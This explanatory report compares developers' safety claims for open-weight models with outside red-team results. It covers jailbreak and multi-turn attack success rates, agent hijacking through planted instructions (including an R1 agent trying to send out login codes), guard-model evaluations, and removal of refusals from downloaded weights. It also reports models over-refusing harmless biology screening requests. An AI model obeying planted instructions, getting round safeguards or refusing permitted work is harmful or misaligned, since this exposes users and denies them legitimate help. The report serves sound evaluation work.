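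Selection of the best-scoring variant is harder to detect. A new run removes luck in the sampling of replies, but not luck in the choice of questions. Suppose one of ten variants by chance answers a few more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly than its general ability would predict. An outsider who downloads that variant and asks the same questions will get the same inflated score. Epoch AI's matching results are therefore good evidence that developers didn't invent their scores, but weaker evidence that they didn't pick the best of many variants.

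Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't reveal train–test overlap or selection among similar variants. To detect either, a tester needs new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The size of the drop in score helps to tell them apart, because selection rarely adds more than two or three standard errors. The largest Granite 4.1 model's scores on GSM8K and GSM Symbolic differ by 18.5 points. Its standard error on GSM8K is well under 1 point, so selection can't plausibly explain the gap, but overlap or a faulty harness could.

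DeepSeek V4's deficits of 14 to 17 points are also too large to be explained by luck among variants. But those benchmarks test different skills from GPQA, so they can't show whether V4 had seen GPQA's questions. A tester could learn more by writing new questions that match GPQA Diamond. If V4 scored well below 90% on them while Opus 4.6 stayed near 91%, the most likely explanation would be that V4 had seen the original questions.

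## Whether good safety scores predict resistance to attack

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model whose performance CAISI tested, can appear safe or unsafe depending on how people ask for harmful help. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes tests by FAR.AI, a non-profit that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The model blocked every direct harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area.

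The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest reused a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked without changes. The model stayed nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, so its harmful answers were probably useful. Struppek and colleagues don't say how many requests they sent or who judged the replies, but judging errors could hardly explain a jump from 0% to 98%.

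DeepSeek could truthfully have advertised a 100% refusal rate on those direct requests. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), an academic study, reports the same weakness in earlier DeepSeek models, which handled direct harmful questions well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Single prompts and conversations

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Cisco security researchers Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then tried to steer it towards harmful output over several turns of conversation. One language model played the attacker and another judged the results. On average, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with single prompts and 64% of the time in conversations.

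Cisco's single-prompt test also included jailbreaks, so Cisco was comparing weaker attacks with stronger ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tied for the best single-prompt result, with about 65 of 1,024 attacks succeeding (6%). In conversations, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against Phi-4 and 40% against gpt-oss-20b. Mistral Large 2 did worst on both tests, with attacks succeeding 22% of the time with single prompts and 93% in conversations.

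Google's Gemma 3 1B ranked fifth of the eight models for resistance to single-prompt attacks but first for resistance to attacks over a conversation, which succeeded 26% of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on safety training may explain this. But Gemma is by far the smallest of the eight, with 1 billion parameters, and it may have lost track of long conversations before writing anything useful to an attacker.

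Attack success depended more on the model than on the type of attack. Cisco used five conversational strategies, and under each one, attacks succeeded least often against Gemma and second least often against gpt-oss. No model's attack success rate varied by more than 16 percentage points between strategies, while the rates for Gemma and Mistral differed by at least 56 points under every strategy.

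Cisco warns that its judge made mistakes and that repeating the test might give different figures. Judge errors as large as those in the eight-country language test could badly distort a rate of 6%, but they couldn't account for the whole rise from 13% to 64%.

OpenAI had published its own jailbreak results for gpt-oss-20b, with refusal rates between 96.0% and 98.2%, or attack success rates of 1.8% to 4.0%. These are fairly close to Cisco's 6.35% for single prompts. Someone relying on OpenAI's figures would have had a decent idea of how the model handles one hostile prompt, but would have underestimated the attack success rate in conversations by a factor of about ten or more.

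### DeepSeek's explanation for a bad score

DeepSeek's safety report on R1, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compared the model with other leading models on six public benchmarks. DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as the others, except on HarmBench, where it did much worse. It attributed that gap to copyright prompts, because R1 wrote out song lyrics when it should have refused. DeepSeek took the results for four of the six benchmarks from HELM, an independent testing platform, so part of its claim rested on outside tests.

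Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1 on 50 HarmBench prompts a few months earlier, and all 50 attacks succeeded, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). Song lyrics can't explain that result, since R1's failures included cybercrime instructions and recipes for chemical concoctions, according to Fortune (2025). But Fortune describes the prompts as jailbreaks, so this was probably a harder test than DeepSeek's.

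CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models on requests such as phishing and malware. It also notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service.

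If a user's message to DeepSeek's service contains a word from a list, a second model reviews the conversation and the service can withdraw the reply. DeepSeek says this check makes the service much safer, especially against jailbreaks, and recommends that anyone who deploys R1 add a similar one. CAISI's results therefore don't contradict DeepSeek's claims about its service, but they indicate what a company can expect if it downloads the weights and deploys them without such a check.

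CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads to make it abandon its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. None of the six benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison tested agent hijacking, so a reader couldn't have used them to predict these results.

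### GLM-5.2 and the way a request is framed

Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai published no results on the model's safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. CAISI tested both, using language models to grade compliance with harmful requests, and got mixed results:

- It sent 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best.
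- It gave the model 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software, with no stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused, over as many as 300 messages per task.
- It asked sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models.
- It tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood an automated search for new attacks better than the other open-weight models, though not as well as the closed American ones.

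Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

The non-profit SaferAI got a more alarming result from the same model, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that could help both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. On *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biology requests run on 52 models, GLM-5.2 scored 33.4% at refusing the requests it should refuse.

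These results seem to conflict because the testers made different kinds of requests. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 refuses hacking requests that sound malicious but helps with technical work that could be used maliciously when the request doesn't sound malicious. A model that treated documents the same way would refuse to write a "fake sick note" but would write a doctor's letter for someone who didn't mention that it was fake. Z.ai could have published an excellent refusal score by testing only requests that sound malicious.

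CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the replies contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so an attacker might get past a refusal but receive only a vague answer. Measuring detail is a useful check on attack success rates, in which a vague answer can count the same as a complete set of instructions.

The joint British and American study of Kimi K3 in July 2026 mainly tested hacking ability, but NIST also reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to build software attacks or carry out offensive operations. The institutes gave it 41 software flaws to exploit and 10 attempts at breaking into a simulated company network. It never gained full control of a target through the software flaws, but it completed the network attack in one of its 10 attempts. The institutes tested the closed American models with the outer safeguards switched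 off, so the study doesn't compare how well the models refuse.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then tested the model for Anthropic, a competitor. They report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The delay is evidence of effort, but Z.ai would need to compare the safeguards before and after the delay to show that the extra work helped.

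### Claims and results side by side

The table pairs developers' statements about safety with outsiders' findings. Chang and colleagues collected most of the 2025 statements from model cards and technical reports. Where a row gives two percentages, the first is Cisco's attack success rate for single prompts and the second is its rate for conversations.

| Model | Developer's statement | Outside attack result | Same hazard? |
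|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Refused 96.0% to 98.2% in jailbreak tests | 6.35%, 39.66% | Yes for single prompts, no for conversations |
| DeepSeek R1 | About as safe as rivals, except on HarmBench | All 50 HarmBench prompts succeeded | Partly: same benchmark, but with jailbreaks |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Strong on some safety benchmarks, with "room for improvement" on others | 7.42%, 48.36% | No: general benchmarks against jailbreaks |
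| Phi-4 | Took steps against malicious fine-tuning | 6.35%, 54.20% | No |
| Gemma 3 1B | "Rigorous safety protocols" and a "low risk level" for misuse | 15.33%, 25.86% | Too vague to match |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Developers can tailor safety to their own use | 16.70%, 87.02% | No score to compare |
| Mistral Large 2 | The model has no moderation mechanisms | 21.97%, 92.78% | No score to compare |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety not addressed in the technical report | 12.70%, 86.18% | Nothing published |
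| DeepSeek V3.1 | Safety not addressed in the technical report | 18.07%, 79.65% | Nothing published |
| GLM-5.2 | No safeguard results | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit tasks (CAISI) | Nothing published |
| GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights to strengthen controls | Safeguards bypassed 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano and colleagues) | No score to compare |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.80, 81.19 and 75.57 on three benchmarks | None from these testers | Nothing to compare |

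OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss is the only developer claim closely comparable to an independent test, and it held up reasonably well for single prompts. Most of the other developers made no claim specific enough for an attack test to refute. Mistral's model did worst in Cisco's tests, but Mistral had warned users that it came without moderation.

Developers can make comparison easier by testing rival models alongside their own. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes biology tests on the open model Beam and 12 rival open models, with three attempts at every question. One of the tests is BioTIER, so readers can compare the report's figures for GLM-5.2 with those from BioTIER's own researchers. Beam's developer rated the model's effect on four severe risks, including biological weapons, as limited, and says third-party evaluations supported this rating where they applied.

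Few outsiders have tested Granite's resistance to attack. Cisco, CAISI, SaferAI and FAR.AI tested other models in the studies described here, perhaps because testers who worry about catastrophic misuse prefer models that are famous or good at hacking. The most useful outside evidence is Ai2's comparison, in which the older Granite 3.3 8B did far worse against a well-known jailbreak than on HarmBench. Granite 3.3 8B therefore had at least a mild version of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakness, but the comparison doesn't show whether IBM fixed the problem in Granite 4.1.

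### Ordinary misuse and the worst case

A developer can fairly reply that these attacks measure the worst case. Most people who misuse a chatbot don't run attack software against it, and blunt questions may be close to what they type. The industry consortium MLCommons built its AILuminate benchmark around such people. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says version 1.0 covers single English prompts from a "naive or moderately knowledgeable user" with malicious or vulnerable intent, and doesn't test sustained interactions.

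On this view, a good benchmark score and a terrible attack result can both be right. If a is the share of harmful requests that come with a working attack, b is the success rate of blunt requests and w is the success rate of attacks, then the overall share of harmful requests that succeed is:

(1 − a)b + aw

FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro helped with none of the harmful requests made without an attack (b = 0) and about 99% of those made with one (w ≈ 0.99). If 1% of harmful requests use such an attack, the model helps with about 1% of all harmful requests, and its benchmark score is close to what the company running it will see. If 20% use one, the model helps with about 20%.

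Once somebody posts a working jailbreak after a model's release, people with no skill can copy it, and what was the worst case becomes ordinary misuse. FAR.AI's quickest attack had been public since the previous DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek can't block it in copies that people have already downloaded.

Average scores also give equal weight to all harmful requests, however serious. Someone refused help with a weapon has more reason to keep trying than someone refused a fake sick note, who may just write it by hand. Attacks are therefore likely to be concentrated among the most serious requests.

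The reply also assumes that the attacker is the user. Suppose a hospital lets only its own doctors use an agent that reads incoming email and drafts letters. The doctors may be trustworthy, but anyone can send the hospital an email with hidden instructions for the agent. Here, hijacking tests such as CAISI's matter more than a benchmark of rude or criminal questions. If the agent saw only text that the doctors wrote, the developer's argument would be much stronger.

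Conversations fall between ordinary use and deliberate attack, since ordinary users also try again after a refusal. But Cisco's attacker followed deliberate strategies, so its average success rate of 64% is probably too high for a user who simply keeps asking.

### Whether the rankings agree

Ordinary benchmarks could still be useful if they ranked models in the same order as attack tests. A buyer could then choose the model with the best published score, even if that score greatly overstated its resistance to attack.

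*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) directly compares models' safety benchmark scores with their resistance to attack. The company Superagent carried out the study for the cloud provider Ubicloud, which published it. Superagent tested three open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.8 in five areas: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, ignoring planted instructions, protecting secrets and sticking to source documents. It first used public benchmarks with their usual judges. Then an AI agent invented its own attacks, changing its approach when one failed. The agent made 12 to 15 attempts per model in each area, and Superagent counted a success only if it worked again on a second run and survived two reviews.

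| Model | Public benchmarks | Index under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

The models rank in the same order in both score columns, where higher is better. This would happen by chance only one time in 24. But the two tests weren't independent, because the attacking agent saw the benchmark scores and used them to look for each model's weaknesses. The gap between Kimi and Nemotron is also small enough to be luck.

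The gaps between models changed far more than their order. Kimi was about one point behind Claude on the benchmarks and 32 points behind it under attack. Some of this change comes from stricter scoring. Superagent counted a failure if harmful material or a secret appeared in the model's written reasoning, even if the final answer was a proper refusal. A business that never shows or stores that reasoning is less exposed than the index suggests.

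The benchmark and attack rankings also differed on resistance to planted instructions, which matter most for agents. On the benchmarks, DeepSeek scored 59 and the other three models scored above 99. Under attack, DeepSeek came second with 58, ahead of Kimi with 40 and Nemotron with 8, which failed 11 of 12 attacks. With only a dozen or so attempts per model, the scores are imprecise, and Ubicloud presents them as a rough guide.

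DeepSeek V4 Pro's results also show that a model's score on one jailbreak test can be a poor predictor of its score on another. One set of public jailbreaks in Superagent's benchmarks succeeded 11% of the time, while FAR.AI's three attacks almost always worked. Yet the model refused plain harmful requests more often in FAR.AI's test (100%) than on HarmBench (70.5%). HarmBench's copyright prompts may explain part of that gap, since FAR.AI asked only about severe harms.

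AILuminate and Cisco's study can also be compared, but only by developer, because they tested different versions of the models. Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE got AILuminate's second-highest grade, "Very Good". Two Llama 3.1 models got "Good" and Mistral Large got "Fair". In Cisco's conversations, Gemma and Phi again did better than Llama, which did better than Mistral. Agreement this close would arise by chance about one time in twelve. It suggests that some developers put more work into safety across several releases, and that this work improves results on both kinds of test.

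In Cisco's tests, the rank correlation between the models' results on single prompts and in conversations is 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It rises to 0.83 without the tiny Gemma model. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

A buyer can therefore learn more from a bad score than from a good one. Mistral did worst on Cisco's single prompts and DeepSeek did worst on Superagent's benchmarks, and each also came last overall under stronger attacks. These results support using published scores to rule models out. To choose between two models that both score in the nineties, a buyer needs results from attacks on the kind of system it plans to run.

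### Where open models did as well or better

Outside tests sometimes rank open models above closed ones. On MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 MoE were graded "Very Good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were graded "Good". "Very Good" means that a model gave fewer than half as many violating replies as a reference based on the best small open models, and "Good" means that it gave between half and one and a half times as many. The weakest model, Ai2's OLMo 7B, was also open, and was graded "Poor" for giving more than three times as many violating replies as the reference. MLCommons doesn't list a grade for Granite.

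*BioTIER* tested 52 models on refusing dangerous biology requests. The open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 47.1%, about the same as the closed GPT-5 mini (46.9%). But the full GPT-5 scored 73.4%, and *BioTIER* found no open model close to the best closed ones. DeepSeek V3.1 scored lowest, at 5.6%.

Closed models also differ widely in how hard they are to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The team ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four closed models. It put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 across every area and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no such jailbreak and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. The leaderboard included no open-weight models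 at launch, so it doesn't show how they compare, but buyers can't assume that a closed model is hard to break.

Some closed models rarely refuse hacking tasks when they work as agents. In the main test of *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time.

Strict models can also be less useful for legitimate work. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives results for models asked to screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18. DeepSeek V4 Flash never refused in 141 calls. A biology lab might well prefer DeepSeek for this job, but a model that never refuses would also be useful to an attacker.

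*CyberDualEval* (2026) found the same trade-off in hacking. At one of its scoring thresholds, three open-weight models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe tasks, more than any closed model, but also at 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Five of the seven closed models succeeded at none of the risky tasks. But of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the closed models, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or a switch to a fallback model. The test therefore compared open models with closed services, and provides little evidence of how often the closed models would refuse on their own.

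## Which version of the model a safety figure describes

IBM Research reports that jailbreaks succeed only 0.03% of the time on HarmBench when Granite runs with its guard model. Ai2's HarmBench score of 86.3 for Granite 3.3 8B implies a failure rate of about 14%. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 26.5% for Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model from a group of Swiss universities and research centres. IBM's figure is for Granite with its guard model, so these rates don't directly compare the safety of Granite and Apertus. The Apertus rate is almost 900 times IBM's figure, but the rate implied by Ai2's score for Granite is also more than 400 times IBM's figure.

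The three figures describe different systems. IBM attacked Granite while Granite Guardian screened the conversation, but Ai2 and the Apertus team each tested a model on its own. The attacks and judges probably differed too. None of the figures covers a modified copy of a model.

| Version | Who runs it | What its safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Released model alone | Anyone who downloads the weights and adds nothing | The developer's safety training |
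| Model with a guard | A business that installs both | Both models, and how readily the guard blocks text |
| Modified copy | Anyone who has altered the weights | What the model knows, and how much safety training is left |

An accurate safety figure for one version of a model is a poor guide to the safety of another. Suppose a guard checks every reply. If m is the share of attacks that get a harmful reply from the model, and g is the share of those replies that the guard lets through, then attacks on the whole system succeed at a rate of m × g. A rate of 0.03% could come from a very safe model with a poor guard (m = 0.1%, g = 30%) or from an unsafe model with an excellent guard (m = 30%, g = 0.1%). Without the guard, the rate rises to 0.1% for the safe model and 30% for the unsafe one.

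### How Granite Guardian works

IBM made its guard by training Granite 3.0 language models to answer a yes-or-no question about a text (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, *Granite Guardian*, 2024). The guard also gives a confidence score, so a business can decide how suspicious a text has to be before the software blocks it.

IBM hired people through DataForce to label 7,000 pairs of prompts and replies, with three people judging each pair. It then ran an early version of the guard model on new examples and sent people 1,000 of those with the least certain predictions. IBM also used language models to write further examples, some of them harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. For the harmful ones, it used 24 strategies for disguising a request.

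The human labellers' agreement was 0.725 for jailbreaks and at least 0.817 for every other category of prompt. The lower agreement on jailbreaks is understandable, because whether a prompt is a jailbreak depends partly on the user's intent, but it means that the labels are least reliable for the risk that IBM's 0.03% figure concerns.

Because IBM built Guardian from Granite, the two may also fail on the same attacks. Suppose Granite fails on 10% of attacks and Guardian misses 10% of harmful replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through. If Guardian misses half of Granite's harmful replies because the same disguise works on both, 5% get through.

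### Behind the 0.03% figure

IBM Research gives the figure in one sentence of its bug bounty announcement. It doesn't name the versions of Granite and Guardian, the attacks or the judge, or give Granite's result without the guard. IBM doesn't appear to have published the method anywhere else, and its current page on Granite's safety doesn't include the figure.

A rate that rounds to 0.03% requires at least one success in about 2,900 to 4,000 attempts. Ai2's version of HarmBench has 320 prompts, so IBM must have tried each prompt several times or in several disguises. That would be a tougher test than trying each prompt once, and the result would be impressive if the attacks were strong.

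The attacks in IBM's HarmBench test may have resembled ones Guardian was trained on. Padhi and colleagues generated some of its training data with automated attack programs aimed at Granite and Mixtral models. If the test used similar programs, Guardian had an advantage it would not have against a new kind of attack. IBM also gives no false-alarm rate with the figure, so Guardian may have stopped some attacks by blocking so broadly that it also stopped harmless requests.

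### What GuardBench measures

Outsiders have tested Guardian on its own. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a benchmark for guard models. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and includes prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Guardian models took six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. The best four scored 86% or 85%, while the Nvidia and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. IBM had trained Guardian only on English, so the result is fairly good evidence that it works in languages it was not trained on.

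GuardBench reports F1 scores. A guard that catches 86% of harmful texts, and is right 86% of the time when it flags a text, scores 86%. Such a guard misses one harmful text in seven, so even a first-place guard can miss a lot. This is consistent with the 0.03%, because in IBM's test an attacker had to get past Granite as well.

IBM still advertises the six places in the ranking on its safety page, which now offers Guardian 4.1. The three highest-ranked models in IBM Research's article were versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. Guardian 4.1 may well be better than all three, but the ranking of earlier versions can't show that.

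### Guards and unfamiliar prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and recorded how often each made the right decision. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, often presenting a suspicious request as research or ordinary business.

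| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

The guards did much worse on the new prompts. The best guard on public prompts got only a third of the new ones right. A program that blocked everything would have got 93%, because the guards were supposed to block 135 of the 145 new prompts. Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

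The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the company's vendor database. This could be the start of a fraud or a genuine question. A guard that lets it through may just have a different threshold for harm from Young's, which would have nothing to do with memorised test questions. Comparing results on public and new prompts of matching difficulty would better separate the two explanations.

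A small drop in score from public prompts to new ones doesn't show that a guard is accurate, because a guard that guessed at random would show almost no drop. Young nonetheless recommends judging guards mainly by this drop, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranks first, at 6.5 points. Guardian 3.3 8B scored far better on the public prompts and about as well on the new ones, given a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is the better choice for a business deciding between the two.

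The 5B model's poor result is odd, because it ranked third on GuardBench. In about 11% of its responses, it wrote an ordinary chatbot answer instead of classifying the prompt, so when asked to check a request for a fake sick note, it might write the note. Young attributes this to the model's origins as a general assistant, but the test setup could also be partly to blame. The 5B model blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and let through 12.5%, so Young's software apparently found no clear verdict for the remaining 38% or so. Young checked whether different instructions changed the results for five of the guards, but not for Guardian 3.2 5B.

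The study has other weaknesses. Young is the only author, and the prompt counts listed for its five sources add up to 1,545, which is 100 too many. It also used only single prompts in English and tested the guards only on prompts. A guard that also checks replies could detect a problem it missed in the prompt.

Guardian 3.3 8B blocked 77.1% of all the harmful prompts in the study and missed 22.9%. If it missed the same share of Granite 3.3's failures in Ai2's HarmBench test, about 3% of requests would get through, roughly a hundred times IBM's figure. IBM's figure could still be right, because HarmBench's requests may be easier to recognise than Young's, but the result depends heavily on details that IBM hasn't published.

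False alarms are also a problem. Guardian 3.3 8B failed to allow 12% of harmless prompts. If a hospital's staff send 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are harmful, a guard with that error rate would stop about 1,200 harmless messages to catch at most ten harmful ones. Young's harmless prompts came partly from a set designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rate for hospital messages might be much lower, but the hospital would have to measure it.

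Testers disagree about how to weigh missed harmful content against false alarms. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guards on 79,331 samples, treats the share of harmful content a guard catches as the critical measure. Artificial Analysis, in a project with Nvidia, argues that a benchmark has to measure misses, false alarms, speed and cost together because their importance varies by product. The argument is sound, though Nvidia makes guard models itself. A hospital, for example, may prefer a guard that misses a few insults to one that blocks questions about morphine.

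### What the bug bounty can establish

IBM's bug bounty covers flaws in either Granite or its guard model, Guardian, according to HackerOne, and IBM will pay out at most $100,000 in total. IBM Research argues that there is little point in jailbreaking an unguarded model with attacks that Guardian can already stop.

Having patient people attack the system is a sensible way to find weaknesses that a fixed benchmark would miss, because a person who gets blocked can work out why and try something else. It is also a realistic test. IBM publishes Guardian's weights too, so an attacker can practise on a private copy of the whole system before trying a real one.

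IBM and HackerOne announced the programme before the first researchers had started. Neither company seems to have published any results since, including how many people took part, how many jailbreaks they found and how much IBM paid them. A full list of successful attacks would show buyers whether skilled people can break the system within a few hours or need weeks, and which kinds of harmful output they can get from it. It wouldn't give a success rate unless it also included the number of failed attempts.

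### Why a download's safeguards can come off

Anyone can run the main model without the guard, and removing the model's own refusals isn't much harder. Safety training mostly teaches a model to decline certain requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, and anyone who has those weights can change them.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues from FAR.AI tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes before and after removing their safeguards. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biological weapons, while the copies without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The original Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied fairly often.

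Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge. With or without them, accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. One of the two removal techniques barely affected the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. The other made the answers noticeably worse, though less so in larger models.

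To combine knowledge and willingness, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this number for the stripped copy minus the number for the original. Suppose the smallest and largest Llama models both comply with 5% of dangerous requests with their safeguards and 95% without them. Removing the safeguards raises the small model's score from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. Someone who tested only the originals would find the two models almost equally safe, although the stripped copies differ much more. In the actual measurements, the safety gap widened as the models grew.

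The measure is crude. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would score about 0.25. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous procedure, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their figure may overstate how much the models could help in practice. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. But the jump in compliance from 5% to 95% doesn't depend on the formula, and it matters more to anyone reading a model card.

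Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes Granite on old discharge letters may end up with a less cautious model than the one IBM tested.

### Figures from before and after

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish results from both before and after they apply safeguards. A model may give few harmful answers because its safeguards work or because it lacks the knowledge to produce them, and a single figure can't show which.

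Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with closed models. On chemistry questions relevant to weapons, OpenAI's o1 scored between 70% and 75% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. Both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests on the same topics, so they look similar on a refusal test, but o1 would be more worrying if its safeguards failed. GPT-4o scored about as high as o1 on the chemistry questions and complied with half of the dangerous requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-sounding questions to estimate the models' knowledge.

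For a closed model, the figure from before safeguards describes what could happen if the weights leaked or an attack got through. With an open-weight model, anyone can produce something close to the version without safeguards soon after release. Yet developers of open models disclosed less than developers of closed ones. Bowen and colleagues compared published reports and found that Meta gave only a brief statement, without numbers, about Llama 3.1's usefulness for weapons, and that Alibaba reported only basic tests of the finished Qwen 2.5. IBM couldn't have supplied figures from both before and after safeguards either, because it didn't test Granite 3 before its safety training.

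Publishing raw scores could help malicious people identify the model most worth stripping of its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues accept, as a minimum, that a developer disclose only whether the model crosses a danger threshold the developer set in advance. They also want government institutes to test the version without safeguards under strict security.

### Developers who test stripped copies

The Apertus team built its release process around this problem. Xu and colleagues reason that anyone can remove a model's refusals after release, so the team has to find out how useful the model would be to a malicious person without them. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the team removed the safeguards from copies of each candidate and tested those copies by hand, alongside the normal versions, and a bad enough result could have stopped the release.

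They also gave outside bodies early access. Spiez Lab, part of the Swiss civil protection office, looked at chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking ability, and the Swiss defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed overall risk.

The stripped copies produced realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but according to Xu and colleagues, none were complete enough to follow at home or added to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for hacking and well behind other common open-weight models. These conclusions apply to a fairly narrow threat, because the team assumed a moderately skilled person working at home and excluded biological and nuclear weapons, given the equipment and materials needed to make them. The team keeps its detailed criteria private because people could misuse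 them, but provides the full report on request.

Without these tests, the HarmBench figures would be hard to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but with 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks. The jailbreaks worked even though alignment training had raised the model's refusal rate on difficult but mostly harmless requests from 3.6% to 81.5%. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against misuse is the model's limited ability. That protection remains if the safeguards are removed, but it will shrink if later versions become more capable.

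OpenAI's published jailbreak results for gpt-oss describe the model as released, but OpenAI also tested the model after fine-tuning it for hostile purposes. A developer that reports both kinds of result gives readers some idea of what the model will do for an ordinary user and what a determined person could turn it into.

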